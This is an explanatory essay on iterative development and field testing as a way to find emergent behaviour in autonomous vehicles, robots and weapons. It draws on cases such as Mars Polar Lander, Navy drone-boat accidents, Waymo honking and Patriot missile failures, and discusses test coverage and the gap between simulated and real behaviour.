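# Iterative development and field testing as a way to manage emergent behaviour in autonomous robots and weapons

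## What emergent properties are and why developers turned to iteration

In iterative development with field testing, developers put an early version of a machine to limited use in its real setting, watch how it behaves, fix what goes wrong and release the next version more widely. Makers of driverless cars, robots and drones use the method to find emergent properties, which are behaviours of a whole system that come from interactions and do not appear when engineers test the parts alone. The method came from software engineering and weapons procurement, and people still dispute extending it to machines that can hurt bystanders.

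NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in December 1999, is an example of the problem. Each of its three legs had a magnetic sensor, and the software shut down the descent engines when a sensor detected contact with the ground. SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* gives the review board's explanation of the loss. Tests on an engineering unit showed that a sensor could give a false touchdown signal as the legs unfolded, while the lander still hung from its parachute. The software counted such a signal as a landing if it lasted for two consecutive readings, and the programmers had no requirement to clear false signals first. The engines therefore probably shut down in mid-air. The board called the evidence compelling, though it had no flight data to confirm the explanation.

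On this account the legs unfolded as designed and the software met its written requirements. Engineers tested the whole lander system on the ground, but a wiring error kept the false signals from appearing, and they did not repeat the test with the wiring corrected. The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson has built a method of hazard analysis around such cases. Her method, described in *STPA Handbook*, assumes that accidents can come from unsafe interactions between components even when none of them has failed.

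### Terms

An autonomous system is a machine that senses, decides and acts for some period without continuous human control. In *Acquisition Challenges of Autonomous Systems*, Tate and Sparrow (2018) divide its work into perception (building a picture of the surroundings), reasoning (working out what the picture implies) and selection (choosing an action). Both work at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the Pentagon.

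Many such machines contain a learned component, which engineers develop using data or trial and error instead of writing explicit rules for its behaviour. The most common kind is a neural network, whose output Tate and Sparrow compare to a hunch. Training makes the hunches accurate, but an engineer who traces the code to find out why the network gave a particular answer sees only a large number of weighted sums.

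Verification means checking that a system meets its written specification, while validation means checking that it does what its users need in real use. Because the specification did not cover false signals, the lander's software could pass verification and still fail validation.

A developmental test is run during development to find faults and measure performance under controlled conditions. Tate and Sparrow sort its purposes into characterisation (how is the system behaving?), diagnosis (why is it misbehaving?) and certification (has it reached an agreed goal?), and warn that one test event seldom serves all three. In an operational test, typical users operate the system under conditions as close to real use as the testers can arrange. The US Army long assigned the two kinds of test to separate commands.

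### Surprise and interaction

Writers on the subject use "emergent" in two senses. It can describe a property that surprises someone who knows how the system works internally, or one that arises from interaction, whether or not it surprises anyone.

Ronald and Sipper (2001), in *Surprise versus unsurprise*, make the surprise sense of emergence precise with a three-condition test. First, the designer describes local interactions between components in one language, L1, which for a robot covers sensor readings and motor commands. Second, an observer who is fully aware of the design describes the running system's behaviour in a different language, L2, with phrases such as "avoids obstacles" or "follows walls". Third, the causal link between the two descriptions is not obvious to the observer. Because people surprise easily, Ronald and Sipper focus on how hard the observer must work to get from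 L1 to L2, and whether the surprise fades once the work is done.

Tate and Sparrow define emergent behaviour as high-level behaviour that is hard to predict from the characteristics of the individual elements. This comes close to defining emergence as surprise, but their examples better fit the sense in which emergence results from interaction. One is gridlock, which no single driver produces and which is familiar to city drivers. Another is that people on a satellite link tend to talk and pause at the same moments, because ordinary speech patterns combine with the delay on the line.

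Defining emergence by interaction is more reliable for judging safety than defining it by surprise. Ronald and Sipper accept that emergence can subside as engineers gain experience with a process, so a robot could lose an emergent property while behaving exactly as before, and any hazard would remain. Surprise still matters to people who plan tests, because they can write a test only for an interaction that somebody has thought of. The Pentagon weapons directive excerpted in the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) requires analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior", where the word "unanticipated" distinguishes surprise from emergence.

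Ronald and Sipper use their test to separate two kinds of engineering. In their first story, an engineer lays painted guide lines through an office for a mail cart. The client asks in L2 terms for a cart that visits certain areas and does not get stuck, and the engineer answers in L1 terms with a track layout. He knows from geometry and experience with such carts what the layout will do. Ronald and Sipper call the result "unsurprise", which classical engineering always seeks.

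In the other story, the same client wants a robot to clear rubbish from the floor at night. The engineer evolves its controller, using a program that breeds candidate controllers and selects among them by how well they perform. Tests show that the robot clears 72% of the items it finds, and the client is satisfied. The engineer cannot fully explain the result in terms of sensors and control algorithms. If the client moves the robot to a new building or changes the disposal policy, the engineer can only evolve the controller again on the spot. Ronald and Sipper call this "unsurprising surprise", meaning surprise that persists but stays within bounds and that everyone has agreed to live with.

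The contrast holds for the two robots, but the two kinds of engineering differ less sharply than it suggests. Mars Polar Lander was classically engineered, with explicit rules and no learned components, and an interaction between its parts probably destroyed it. Learned components add the problem that an engineer often cannot trace a behaviour to its cause, even after seeing it.

Ronald and Sipper recommended extremely rigorous testing before launch rather than learning from the field. They also wanted a stringent review of the testing regime whenever a product contains emergent technology. They noted that handwriting recognisers had developed odd weaknesses after reaching the market, and that surprises in a product such as anti-lock brakes bring lawsuits. They thought more testing should make such surprises the engineer's problem again instead of the customer's. The case for field trials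 depends on the further claim that some surprises will get through any such regime.

### The sequential model and what it assumes

In the sequential model of development, a customer specifies a product, a contractor builds it, and testers check it against the specification before it goes into service. Tate and Sparrow use a bridge as an example. Engineers work out the traffic, geology, current and wind, so they know before construction how much load the bridge will carry. Testing only has to confirm that the builders followed the drawings. Tate and Sparrow write that no comparable engineering science currently exists for autonomous systems. For all but the simplest systems, nobody can know in advance that a given algorithm, trained on given data, will deliver the required performance.

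The model assumes that the requirements are complete. For a new kind of machine they seldom are, partly because users find out what it is good for by using it. The requirements also tend to omit things the machine must not do. A rifle's safety certificate covers whether it might explode in the operator's face, but not whether a soldier might fire it at friendly forces, because armies manage that risk by screening and training soldiers. Tate and Sparrow argue that when a machine takes over the soldier's judgement, designers have to build in prohibitions such as not firing at friendly forces, and testers have to produce evidence that the machine will almost never violate them.

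It also assumes that the design is fixed by the time formal testing starts. Operational testers normally want an article that is "production representative", a phrase that refers to tooling and production lines. This idea fits learned components poorly, because retraining one on different data changes its performance even though the hardware is identical.

It also assumes that the test phase ends. US defence programmes pass a decision point called Milestone B, after which the technology is supposed to be mature and the remaining work predictable in cost and schedule. Cost estimators assume that experimentation is over by then. Tate and Sparrow expect autonomous systems to need experimentation well past that point, which would make standard estimates always too low. Some systems also keep learning after they enter service, so one that worked on delivery may learn faulty behaviour later.

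### Spiral and evolutionary development

Software engineers ran into these difficulties decades earlier. In a 1970 paper, the usual source for the "waterfall" diagram of the sequence, Winston Royce warned that following the sequence in its plain form invited failure, because testing came at the end and a serious fault found there could send the team back to the start. In the 1980s Barry Boehm, then at the contractor TRW, published the spiral model, which is meant to address the greatest uncertainties while the design is still easy to change. In each turn, developers set objectives, identify the largest remaining risks, build something to resolve them (often a prototype) and plan the next turn.

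Evolutionary acquisition applies a similar idea to procurement, and the Pentagon made it the preferred strategy in its acquisition rules in the early 2000s. A programme fields a useful first version and adds to it in later versions, so that requirements can change as users report back. The main purpose was to get mature technology to the troops sooner than the old process, which was slow and delivered it late.

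Neither the spiral model nor evolutionary acquisition was devised to catch emergent behaviour. For that purpose, it matters that a spiral can run entirely in a laboratory, whereas evolutionary acquisition puts each version into service and uses that experience to shape the next.

### How defence testers came to iteration

The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan put unmanned aircraft into service faster than testers could adapt. In *Unmanned and Autonomous Systems of Systems Test and Evaluation*, Ferreira, Medvidović and colleagues (2010) cite a rise in flight hours from nearly 165,000 in fiscal 2006 to more than 258,000 in 2007, not counting the Army's small Raven drones. They describe the prevailing approach to testing as over 40 years old. They also quote a 2008 Pentagon research call for, among other things, ways to test systems already deployed.

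At a workshop at Fort Hood, Texas, in August 2009, defence developers and testers described what troubled them most. Ferreira and colleagues compiled a list of their concerns, which included undesirable emergent behaviour and the difficulty of replicating realistic conditions. It also included more ordinary concerns: inexperienced testers, more data than anyone could evaluate, and a wish to stay involved after a test to find out what had caused the results. Ferreira and colleagues proposed planning software that would predict when a test system needs to adapt. Their proposal makes little use of field trials as a source of discovery.

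Weiss, Roberts and Cross had gone further in 2009 in *The System Engineering and Test (TSET) Approach for Unprecedented Systems*. They argued that testing against requirements is sequential by nature and so cannot suit a system that nobody has experience of building, testing or using. Unmanned vehicles from different makers were already operating in war zones with untested capabilities for working together. They wanted to replace final pass-or-fail tests with repeated "discovery experiments", in which developers, testers and users together try out the machine and ways of using it, early enough to change both.

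Weiss and her co-authors use the Predator drone as their main example. It went from concept to deployment in less than 30 months. Its official evaluation found it not operationally effective or suitable, yet it counted as an immediate success because it could send back live video. The case shows that a formal test can miss what users will value. Weiss and her co-authors add that experiments before production might have averted many of the early faults and cost increases, which is plausible but is a conjecture about one aircraft.

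The Pentagon's developmental test office held its first workshop on autonomy in 2015 and others in 2019 and 2022, according to the Department of War's *Autonomous Systems* page. In 2016 Tate and several co-authors questioned the idea of a final exam for autonomous systems. They suggested that sufficient evidence about a system might have to include its entire test history, with performance improving and failure modes disappearing over time. If they are right, testing has no fixed phase that ends with the system passing.

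In a 2018 paper, Tate and Sparrow argued that procurement programmes must develop a design through "iterative experimentation and adjustment" until engineers can predict how it will behave without building it. Early aircraft autopilots were a small-scale example. Engineers could fairly easily make an autopilot hold a bearing and an altitude, but they found it much harder to get pilots and autopilots to work together without occasionally crashing an aeroplane. Tate and Sparrow expected many rounds of testing and redesign, probably continuing after a system enters service. They also proposed a demanding standard, under which a system is dependable to the extent that testers have tried as hard as possible to show that it is not, and have failed.

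Much of this effort was to take place in simulation and on instrumented ranges, with adversarial tests designed to find failures. The early defence literature therefore supports repeated testing more firmly than it supports learning from real use.

### The argument for field trials

The case for managing emergent behaviour through limited use and repair rests on three premises:

1. Some important behaviour arises only from the system's interaction with its real setting.
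2. Tests before release cannot reproduce that setting well enough to bring the behaviour out.
3. Limited use in the real setting can bring it out at a tolerable cost.

A critic can accept any one of these claims and reject the others. Mars Polar Lander shows why each needs separate support. An interaction between the lander's own parts probably destroyed it, and a ground test with correct wiring could have exposed the problem. Such cases call for better tests before release. The argument for field testing depends on cases where behaviour is shaped by traffic, weather, opponents or users' habits, and stays hidden until the machine encounters them.

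The think tank CNAS (2025) observes that technical measures of a module or system may not correlate directly with operational performance. This is a reason to doubt laboratory scores obtained before release, but it does not establish how much better tests could help. That depends largely on the size of the reality gap, the difference between how a system behaves in simulation and in the physical world.

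The machines differ most in how much harm a failure can do. CNAS notes that the failure of an uncrewed platform carries a different risk to human life from the failure of a crewed one, and it recommends that test safety policies take account of this. Having no crew aboard removes the risk to a crew, but not the risk to people on the ground or in nearby vehicles. The third premise also contains a tension, because developers keep a trial tolerable by restricting where, when and how fast the machine operates, and each restriction removes part of the setting that was supposed to bring out the behaviour. A heavily restricted trial can therefore reveal very little. If the behaviour is both rare and catastrophic, a short trial without incident is weak evidence that it is absent.

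## Kinds of behaviour that appear only in deployment

The case for field trials starts from the premise that some important behaviour appears only when a system operates in its real setting. This premise is easier to judge one type of interaction at a time, because testing misses each type for a different reason. The subsystems of one machine can interact with each other, as can the machines in a fleet. A machine also interacts with its operators and with people who want to defeat it, and its past operation can affect how it behaves now. Many accidents involve more than one type of interaction.

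### Between subsystems

Perception, reasoning and selection form a chain that ends in physical action. The Department of Defense guidebook uses the military name for this chain, the observe-orient-decide-act loop. It is a loop because each action changes what the sensors measure next.

Small errors can grow as they pass from one stage to the next. Suppose a boat moves at 15 metres per second and its camera system takes half a second to report a position. By the time the decision program receives the report, the boat has moved seven and a half metres. If the program steers to correct an error that has already changed, it will steer too far, then swing back when the next late report arrives. Noise can also cause errors. When a detection flickers on and off, a program that estimates speed by comparing successive positions has to start again each time, and it may treat one moving vessel as a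 series of new stationary ones. The teams that built two stages may also have made different assumptions, so that one takes an empty reading to mean "no data" and the other takes it to mean "nothing there".

Each stage in these examples could pass its own test. In bench tests, engineers usually give a stage the inputs they expect it to receive, clean and on time, and recorded inputs do not change in response to what the stage does. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with software agents that help commanders. It notes that outputs which are valid for each component may conflict once the components work together, and that the resulting behaviour is hard to attribute to any one of them.

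As far as outsiders can tell, two accidents in US Navy tests off California in 2025 involved faults of this kind. In July, one drone boat stalled unexpectedly. Reuters reported that while officials were trying to fix a software glitch, another struck its starboard side, vaulted over the deck and fell back into the water. Two rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies, had built the boats. *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (The Maritime Executive, 2025) describes footage of the stalled boat adrift and the other approaching at high speed.

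Weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it. The full Reuters report, carried by TRT World, attributes both accidents to a combination of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. This explanation comes from one anonymous person with direct knowledge. The Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment, and nobody has publicly explained why the moving boat failed to avoid the stalled one. The collision could equally belong with fleet behaviour because it involved two machines, and the reported cause is the only reason to place it here.

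More is known about the towing accident in Channel Islands Harbor on 23 June. In DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, a Navy spokesperson says a preliminary investigation found that an "inadvertent command" turned the engine on. The Navy did not answer when asked whether the command came from a person or a malfunction.

Katrina Manson gives a fuller account in her book *Project Maven*, quoted at length in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026). The crews had put the drones' engines in neutral and turned off their autonomy mode, which a safety lock was meant to keep off until the boats were far out to sea. An operator on the dock accidentally sent a message that disabled the lock on one drone. Its autonomy mode came on and required it to keep 80 metres from all other objects, including the towboat it was roped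 to. The drone sped off, alternately accelerating and slowing, and crossed back and forth in front of the towboat until the towboat capsized. The towboat's captain had no way to take control. While he was in the water, the drone turned back and advanced, for reasons that remain unclear, and a second captain put his boat in between. A third boat pulled the first captain out. The emergency had lasted three minutes, and he escaped serious injury.

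If Manson's account is right, the lock responded to a valid message and the separation rule was sensible for open water. A test of the rule alone would have shown a boat moving away from obstacles, as its designers intended. The rule became dangerous when a rope tied the boat to an obstacle. Developers later added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their mode prominently. These changes guard against switching on the autonomy software by accident, but they don't alter how it treats a towboat.

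Both accidents happened during tests, and engineers could have switched on the autonomy mode in a quiet basin with a tow rope attached if they had thought of it. The accidents therefore don't show that only real use could have exposed the problem. They are good evidence that testing parts separately is not enough, but weaker evidence that ground tests of the whole system would have missed it.

### Between machines of one fleet

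A rule that works well for one machine can cause trouble when every machine nearby follows it, since each machine's actions become inputs to the others. Identical machines are especially prone to such trouble because they respond to the same situation in the same way. The number of possible encounters also rises faster than the number of machines. A fleet of *n* machines contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so ten cars make 45 pairs and forty make 780. This is one reason why a small trial can miss behaviour that a large fleet will show.

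In the summer of 2024, Waymo kept idle driverless taxis in a parking lot in San Francisco's South of Market district. The cars had a feature, introduced in January according to Newser, that sounded the horn when another car reversed too close. Neighbours began to hear honking at all hours. Randol White, a resident, says in the Los Angeles Times article *Driverless Waymo taxis disturb peace, sleep in Bay Area by honking* (2024) that he found it funny at first, but it often woke him in the middle of the night.

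*San Francisco residents fed up with self-driving cars that won't stop honking* (Marcus, 2024) reported that the noise tended to peak in the early morning, when few people order rides. Low demand probably left more cars in the lot, where the tight space meant more reversing near other cars, and each close approach set off a horn. Crowding was enough to cause the noise, and the published accounts do not suggest that one honk triggered another. Waymo told Marcus that the feature had been working well in the city, but that it "didn't quite anticipate it would happen so often in our own parking lots".

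According to Newser, Waymo said that its first update had stopped the honking in the lot but led to a jam on the street. A resident had filmed six cars that drove to an adjoining street and appeared to get stuck at the end of a line. Waymo then released a second fix. Digital Trends also describes a failed first patch and a second one that was expected to work. Meanwhile, a neighbour, Sophia Tung, had set up a livestream of the lot, which let the public check Waymo's claim that it had solved the problem. Engadget's *Waymo director says the company's cars won't honk at each other anymore* reports that the livestream recorded cars honking at 4 a.m. after the first patch.

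In a test with one Waymo car and one reversing vehicle, the honk would have been a success, because the feature was meant to avoid low-speed collisions. A simulation of the full lot might have revealed the pattern, but only if somebody had thought to simulate it at night and to count noise as a fault. Nobody had written a requirement about the neighbours' sleep. The problem emerged in real use, with a crowded lot and neighbours who objected to the noise.

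Similar rules can also produce a deadlock, in which each car waits for the others to move. California Insider's *Waymo Vehicle 'Standoff' in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness* reports that Waymo cars made minor contact at low speed and staff had to drive them back to the depot. Ahmed Banafa, a professor at San José State University, commented that human drivers resolve such situations with eye contact and body language. His explanation is plausible, but it is a comment on a viral video, not the result of an investigation.

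### Between machine and operators

People change how they use a machine as they get to know it. If the machine is right nearly every time, an operator who checks its output rarely finds an error, so checking starts to seem like wasted effort. The operator then checks less and gets less practice at spotting errors. This happens faster when the workload is heavy, because busy people drop the checks that seem least useful. When the machine does make a mistake, the operator may no longer be able to catch it.

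The US Army's Patriot, a missile system that defends against aircraft and ballistic missiles, is the standard example. Its radar tracks objects in the air, its software classifies them, and it can fire automatically or with a crew's approval. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado on 23 March, killing its two crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing its pilot.

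The British board of inquiry into the Tornado's loss reported in 2004 that the Patriot's software had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria for that classification were broad because they covered missiles found anywhere in the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The Patriot crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer automatically, but got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. They fired in self-defence. The board found that their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats rather than identifying false alarms. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so the crew lacked a full picture of the surrounding airspace.

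The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported on Patriot's performance in 2005. It described the system as largely automatic and said that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That suits a heavy missile attack, when there is little time to think, but in 2003 there were many friendly aircraft in the sky. The board counted about 41,000 coalition flights and some 60 Patriot fire units. A unit might therefore have observed a friendly aircraft on millions of occasions, enough that even a very unlikely error could be expected to occur.

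This affects how much operators can trust an alarm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the software detects every missile and mistakes one aircraft observation in 100,000 for a missile. On a test range with ten missiles and 100 aircraft observations, a false alarm is very unlikely, so operators learn to trust alarms. In a war with ten missiles and a million aircraft observations, there will be about ten false alarms. An alarm is now as likely to be false as true, so the trust operators learned on the range is no longer justified, even though the software has not changed.

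John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the shootings, criticised both the automation of tasks without enough thought for the people left to supervise them and the training those people received. His explanation fits the evidence, but trust was only one of several causes. The Defense Science Board noted that many training exercises had already shown the identification equipment's poor performance before the war. The war added the traffic and the pressure under which crews made decisions.

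Operators can also change a machine's behaviour without realising it. In *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, the legal scholar Kwik (2025) imagines targeting software that answers officers' typed questions. The software performs reliably in tests, but during an operation, officers under pressure phrase their questions urgently. It then shifts towards speed at the expense of accuracy and wrongly identifies civilians as targets. Simulating a stressful operation might have revealed the problem, but Kwik doubts that this would be dependable, because testers may have different personalities from the real officers and know that they are in a simulation. Because the case is hypothetical, it suggests that the mechanism is plausible but doesn't show how often it occurs.

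Some of what users discover in deployment is useful. In *Prototype Warfare*, Richards argues that the US Navy should put experimental vessels to sea with the fleet to revise its requirements as well as check them. He cites Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, who said forces using drones from the Pentagon's Replicator programme had found uses nobody had considered at the outset. A test plan written from the original requirements would not cover those uses or the hazards that might come with them.

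### Between machine and adversary

An ordinary test samples the situations a machine is likely to meet, while an opponent searches for the ones it handles badly. Suppose a detector recognises 99% of the people in a test set. If someone who wants to get past it can find an approach that falls in the other 1%, and repeat it, the detector will almost never recognise that person. The 99% average is still correct for people who are not trying to hide.

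Learned components are easy to exploit in this way because they pick up whatever regularities their training data contain. A detector trained only on people walking upright may rely on their upright shape and gait. Its developers may not know this, since they had no reason to distinguish "person" from "walking person" in the data. An opponent can exploit the gap without any knowledge of the software by trying something that the developers did not include.

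In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the defence analyst Paul Scharre retells a story from Phil Root of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Engineers spent six days training a detection system on Marines who walked around in front of it. They then put it in the middle of a traffic circle and challenged eight Marines to touch it undetected. All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and another dressed in fir branches and walked like a tree.

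This is one official's recollection of an informal trial, and six days of training would be a low standard for any fielded detector. Still, it shows that finding ways to fool a detector can take little effort, and that testers can look for them before a system reaches a battlefield. The Department of Defense guidebook accordingly recommends adversarial testing. Testers can try the cardboard box and retrain the detector on boxes, but they cannot try every disguise, and a determined opponent will look for a new one after each repair.

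People also try to disrupt civilian machines. In July 2023, a group called Safe Street Rebel published a video that told people in San Francisco to place traffic cones on the hoods of empty driverless taxis, and said that anyone could do it (Fortune, 2023). A car with a cone on its hood will typically stop, because its makers want it to be cautious about obstacles. The group complained that the cars blocked buses and emergency vehicles, and it published the video shortly before state regulators were due to decide whether two companies could expand their services.

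A political dispute led people to put cones on the hoods of self-driving cars and to teach each other how. A bench test could easily have established how a car responds to the cone, but it could not have predicted that people would do this. Once a trick is public, many cars can fail in the same way during the same week, which violates the common assumption in safety estimates that failures happen independently.

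### Between a machine and its own history

A machine that has been running for months may differ from the one that passed its tests. Software that uses online learning keeps adjusting to new data during use. Other software stays fixed but stores maps, records or notes that influence later decisions. Worn brakes take longer to stop a vehicle, and a knocked camera points slightly to one side. The surroundings also change as roads close and seasons alter how things look, while the learned components still reflect the conditions in their training data.

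These changes can reinforce each other. A delivery robot might mark a corridor as blocked because somebody has left a trolley there. It would then choose other routes and never find out that the trolley had gone. A second robot with the same software that found the corridor clear on its first day would behave differently for months. If each day had just two possible outcomes, a robot could have any of more than a billion different histories after 30 days. A test that starts with an empty memory covers only the beginning of these histories.

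Richard and colleagues argue that a software agent that retains memory changes from one week to the next, so evidence from earlier tests can go out of date even if nobody has declared a change or update. Because each output can also become the input to the next step, testers learn less from repeated trials about a long run than about a single answer. They conclude that some of the evidence has to be produced in service, with set conditions under which older evidence expires. They base this on a review of 240 documented testing practices and on reasoning about how agents work, not on failures observed in the field.

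A much older machine provides a documented failure. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The General Accounting Office, the auditor for Congress, explained the cause in a 1992 report. The system's clock counted tenths of a second, and the software converted the count to seconds by multiplying it by one tenth. One tenth has no exact form in binary arithmetic, and the software's 24-bit version was too small by about 0.000000095. The error grew with every tick. The battery had been running for about 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths of a second, so the total error was

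3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds.

The software tracked a missile by predicting its next position and examining only a small region around that point. At a Scud's speed, a timing error of a third of a second shifted the region by several hundred metres. The radar searched the wrong place and found nothing, so the battery did not fire.

Patriot's designers had expected it to move often and to run for only a few hours at a time. Israeli users noticed the drift after eight hours of continuous use and reported it two weeks before the attack. The Army corrected the software and warned units against very long run times, without defining "very long". Field use had revealed the fault, as supporters of field trials argue it can, but the corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the missile struck. A bench test could also have found the fault if someone had left the system running for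 four days.

Some writers on military AI would avoid part of this difficulty by banning online learning after deployment. Kwik notes that this ban is one of several proposed safeguards based on treating uncertainty as a fixed problem to solve in advance. It would stop the software from changing its own behaviour, but not prevent wear, clock drift or changes in the surroundings.

### Emergence and ordinary unreliability

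Field trials also reveal many failures that have little to do with interaction. If a drone's battery overheats in the desert because its cells cannot tolerate the temperature, engineers can reproduce the failure by heating the same battery in a laboratory. The trial was useful, but a better bench test of the battery alone would have found the same fault.

Engineers can separate such failures from emergent ones by replaying the inputs that each component received in the field to that component alone. If a component fails to meet its specification, the failure is ordinary unreliability or a weakness that earlier tests did not cover. If every component meets its specification and the system still misbehaves, the behaviour comes from the interaction. A failure can also involve both. For example, a battery may overheat because an intermittent detection makes the boat repeatedly speed up and stop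 for an hour, in which case replacing the battery leaves the cause in place.

The cases above give mixed results on this test. Waymo's horn rule worked as intended in each car, and the noise arose only with many cars. The drone boat's separation rule became dangerous only when a rope was attached. By contrast, engineers could reproduce the error in the Marines' detector with no Marines present, by showing it a picture of a cardboard box. The interaction accounts only for the opponents' search for that picture. In another hypothetical of this type, from Kwik's paper, drones kill civilians because the pattern of a local garment, seen from one angle, confuses the recognition software. Testers could reproduce the error with the right photograph, though they might never think to take it. Patriot's record in 2003 reflects both classification rules that were too broad and crews who had learned to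 trust them.

The distinction matters because developers often defend field trials by citing the number of faults they found. Faults such as overheated batteries and loose connectors are evidence for longer and harsher bench tests. Only failures in which every component met its specification support the stronger claim that component tests can never be enough, because those failures involve no faulty component for the tests to find. Even then, a test of the complete system, on a range or in simulation, might have produced the same interaction.

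## What laboratory and simulated tests can and cannot show

Developers do much of their testing in laboratories and simulators because real trials are slow and expensive. In *SO-101 Bench*, Hickok (2026) tested eleven control programs for a small robot arm on 916 simulated tasks each, then tried five of them on a real arm for 45 runs each. New hardware takes even longer to test. *Real-World Robot Evolution* estimates that building and testing 1,000 new robots one after another, at 12 hours each, would take about 501 days, while testing 1,000 new control programs on an existing robot would take less than one day.

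In simulation, engineers can repeat a dangerous situation, such as a child running in front of a car, thousands of times without hurting anyone. According to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), Google's Gemini Robotics team deliberately provoked unsafe behaviour in simulation and then reproduced it on the real robot.

A simulator can replay a scene with only one detail changed. If a robot fails after a software update in a scene it used to handle, the engineer knows that the update is responsible. Real equipment changes over time, so Hickok compared the camera view with a reference picture before every real run. Hickok also mentions a laboratory that reported a misaligned camera and objects that wore down during testing.

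In *Software-Defined Defence*, Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) recommend simulated tests because they allow verification to begin at the design stage, before there is a machine to test. They add that methods proven in civilian industry still need validation in contested conditions, where an enemy is trying to make the system fail.

### Counting the combinations

Ordinary testing works well for simple automation. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of anti-lock brakes, which compare an easily understood sensor reading with a threshold. Each extra sensor or action multiplies the number of situations that testers must consider.

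Suppose the test plan for a delivery robot lists twenty factors, such as rain, light, slope and the number of people nearby, and divides each into five levels. The number of possible combinations is

5^20 ≈ 9.5 × 10^13.

A computer running a million tests a second would need about three years to finish them, and at one test a second it would need about three million years.

The usual reply is that few faults depend on all twenty factors. If a fault appears whenever it is both dark and wet, the other eighteen factors don't matter, and a single dark, wet run will find it. Testers can therefore choose runs that together include every combination of levels for every pair of factors. Twenty factors form 190 pairs, each with 25 combinations of levels, so there are 4,750 combinations to cover. Since every run covers 190 of them, a well-chosen set of a few dozen runs is enough.

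Evidence from conventional software supports this approach. In 2004, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo examined recorded failures in several kinds of program and found that none needed more than six conditions to coincide, and most needed far fewer.

A set of tests that covers every pair of conditions can still miss a fault that needs three, such as a low sun, a wet road and a cyclist in a reflective jacket. Three factors with five levels each have 125 combinations, so 45 runs would miss at least 80 of them. Testers can instead cover every combination of three or more factors, but with five levels per factor this takes at least 125 runs for groups of three, 625 for groups of four and 15,625 for groups of six. Richard and colleagues note that such designs also become harder to construct as the number of factors and constraints grows.

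With a fast simulator, testers can often find faults by running random combinations instead of a carefully designed set of tests. If a fault needs particular levels of six factors, and each factor has five levels, one random combination in 15,625 will trigger it, so a million random runs should trigger it about 64 times. Testers therefore need far fewer runs than the 5^20 possible combinations of all 20 factors, provided that the list includes the factors that matter.

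That condition often fails. Testers of a drone boat might vary wave height, speed and nearby traffic but leave out a tow rope, and then no number of runs would reproduce the accident in Channel Islands Harbor. They can also miss a fault that occurs in only part of a level. If they divide the sun's height into five bands of 18 degrees and test the middle of each, their lowest test will be at 9 degrees, and a camera that is blinded only when the sun is between 3 and 6 degrees above the horizon will pass. Testing one value per level works only if the machine behaves much the same throughout that level, and a learned component may not.

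Sparrow and colleagues raise a similar objection to designed experiments in general, arguing that they cannot guarantee adequate coverage because an autonomous system's possible states are too complex and its responses too nonlinear. Random sampling has a different weakness, in their view, because nobody is likely to know how often each situation will arise in service, even without an adversary. Random runs can find a fault, but a tester who doesn't know how often low sun and wet roads coincide cannot convert the simulated failure rate into a real one.

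They recommend software that searches for conditions in which the machine fails, instead of sampling conditions evenly, and instruments that record what the machine perceived, how it reasoned and what it selected. If a robot stops in front of a pedestrian because it misclassified the pedestrian as a lamp post, a test that records only the stop would count this as a success.

### How the reality gap arises

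Test coverage would be a problem even in a perfect simulator, and real simulators are imperfect. A robot arm might, for example, learn in simulation to pick up a full paper cup weighing 300 grams.

When the fingers touch the cup, the simulator has to calculate the forces between them. Many simulators treat both as rigid bodies and update the forces in small steps, 240 times a second in Hickok's case. A real cup bends, so the fingers travel further before they have a grip. A tiny difference in position can also change the outcome, since a finger a millimetre too high may slide over a rim instead of catching it.

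The grip then depends on friction. If each of two fingers presses with force *N*, and the coefficient of friction is *μ*, the cup stays in the hand as long as

2*μN* ≥ *mg*,

where *mg* is the cup's weight, here about 2.9 newtons. With a simulated coefficient of 0.6, each finger has to press with about 2.5 newtons. If the real cup is damp and the coefficient is 0.4, each finger needs about 3.7 newtons. An arm that has learned to press with 3 newtons will hold every simulated cup and drop every damp one.

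Sensors add their own errors. Real depth cameras lose readings on shiny or transparent surfaces, a failure that a simulated camera may not reproduce. Information also arrives late, as in the example of the boat's camera, but a simulator that pauses while the program computes removes this delay.

Finally, somebody else may reach for the cup. A simulated person follows a recording or a programmer's rule, but a real person may hesitate when the arm moves, pull the cup away or try to help. The same difficulty applies to simulated drivers and, with more at stake, to simulated enemies.

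Small mismatches add up over a run. An arm that chooses an action 30 times a second makes 900 choices in half a minute. If a mismatch causes one wrong action in every thousand, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in a run is

1 − 0.999^900 ≈ 59%.

After a wrong action, the arm may be in a position that it never encountered in training, where further errors are more likely.

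*Physical AI* (2026) classifies these mismatches by their source. Wrong friction is a dynamics gap, and a misleading camera image is an observation gap. A distribution gap arises when training leaves out objects or situations that the robot will meet, and an objective gap arises when the simulator counts a result as a success that would be a failure in reality. For example, a simulator might record a successful insertion because a part reached the right depth, even though the part would fall out of a real fixture. Engineers have to identify the gap before they try to close it, since better graphics will not correct inaccurate friction.

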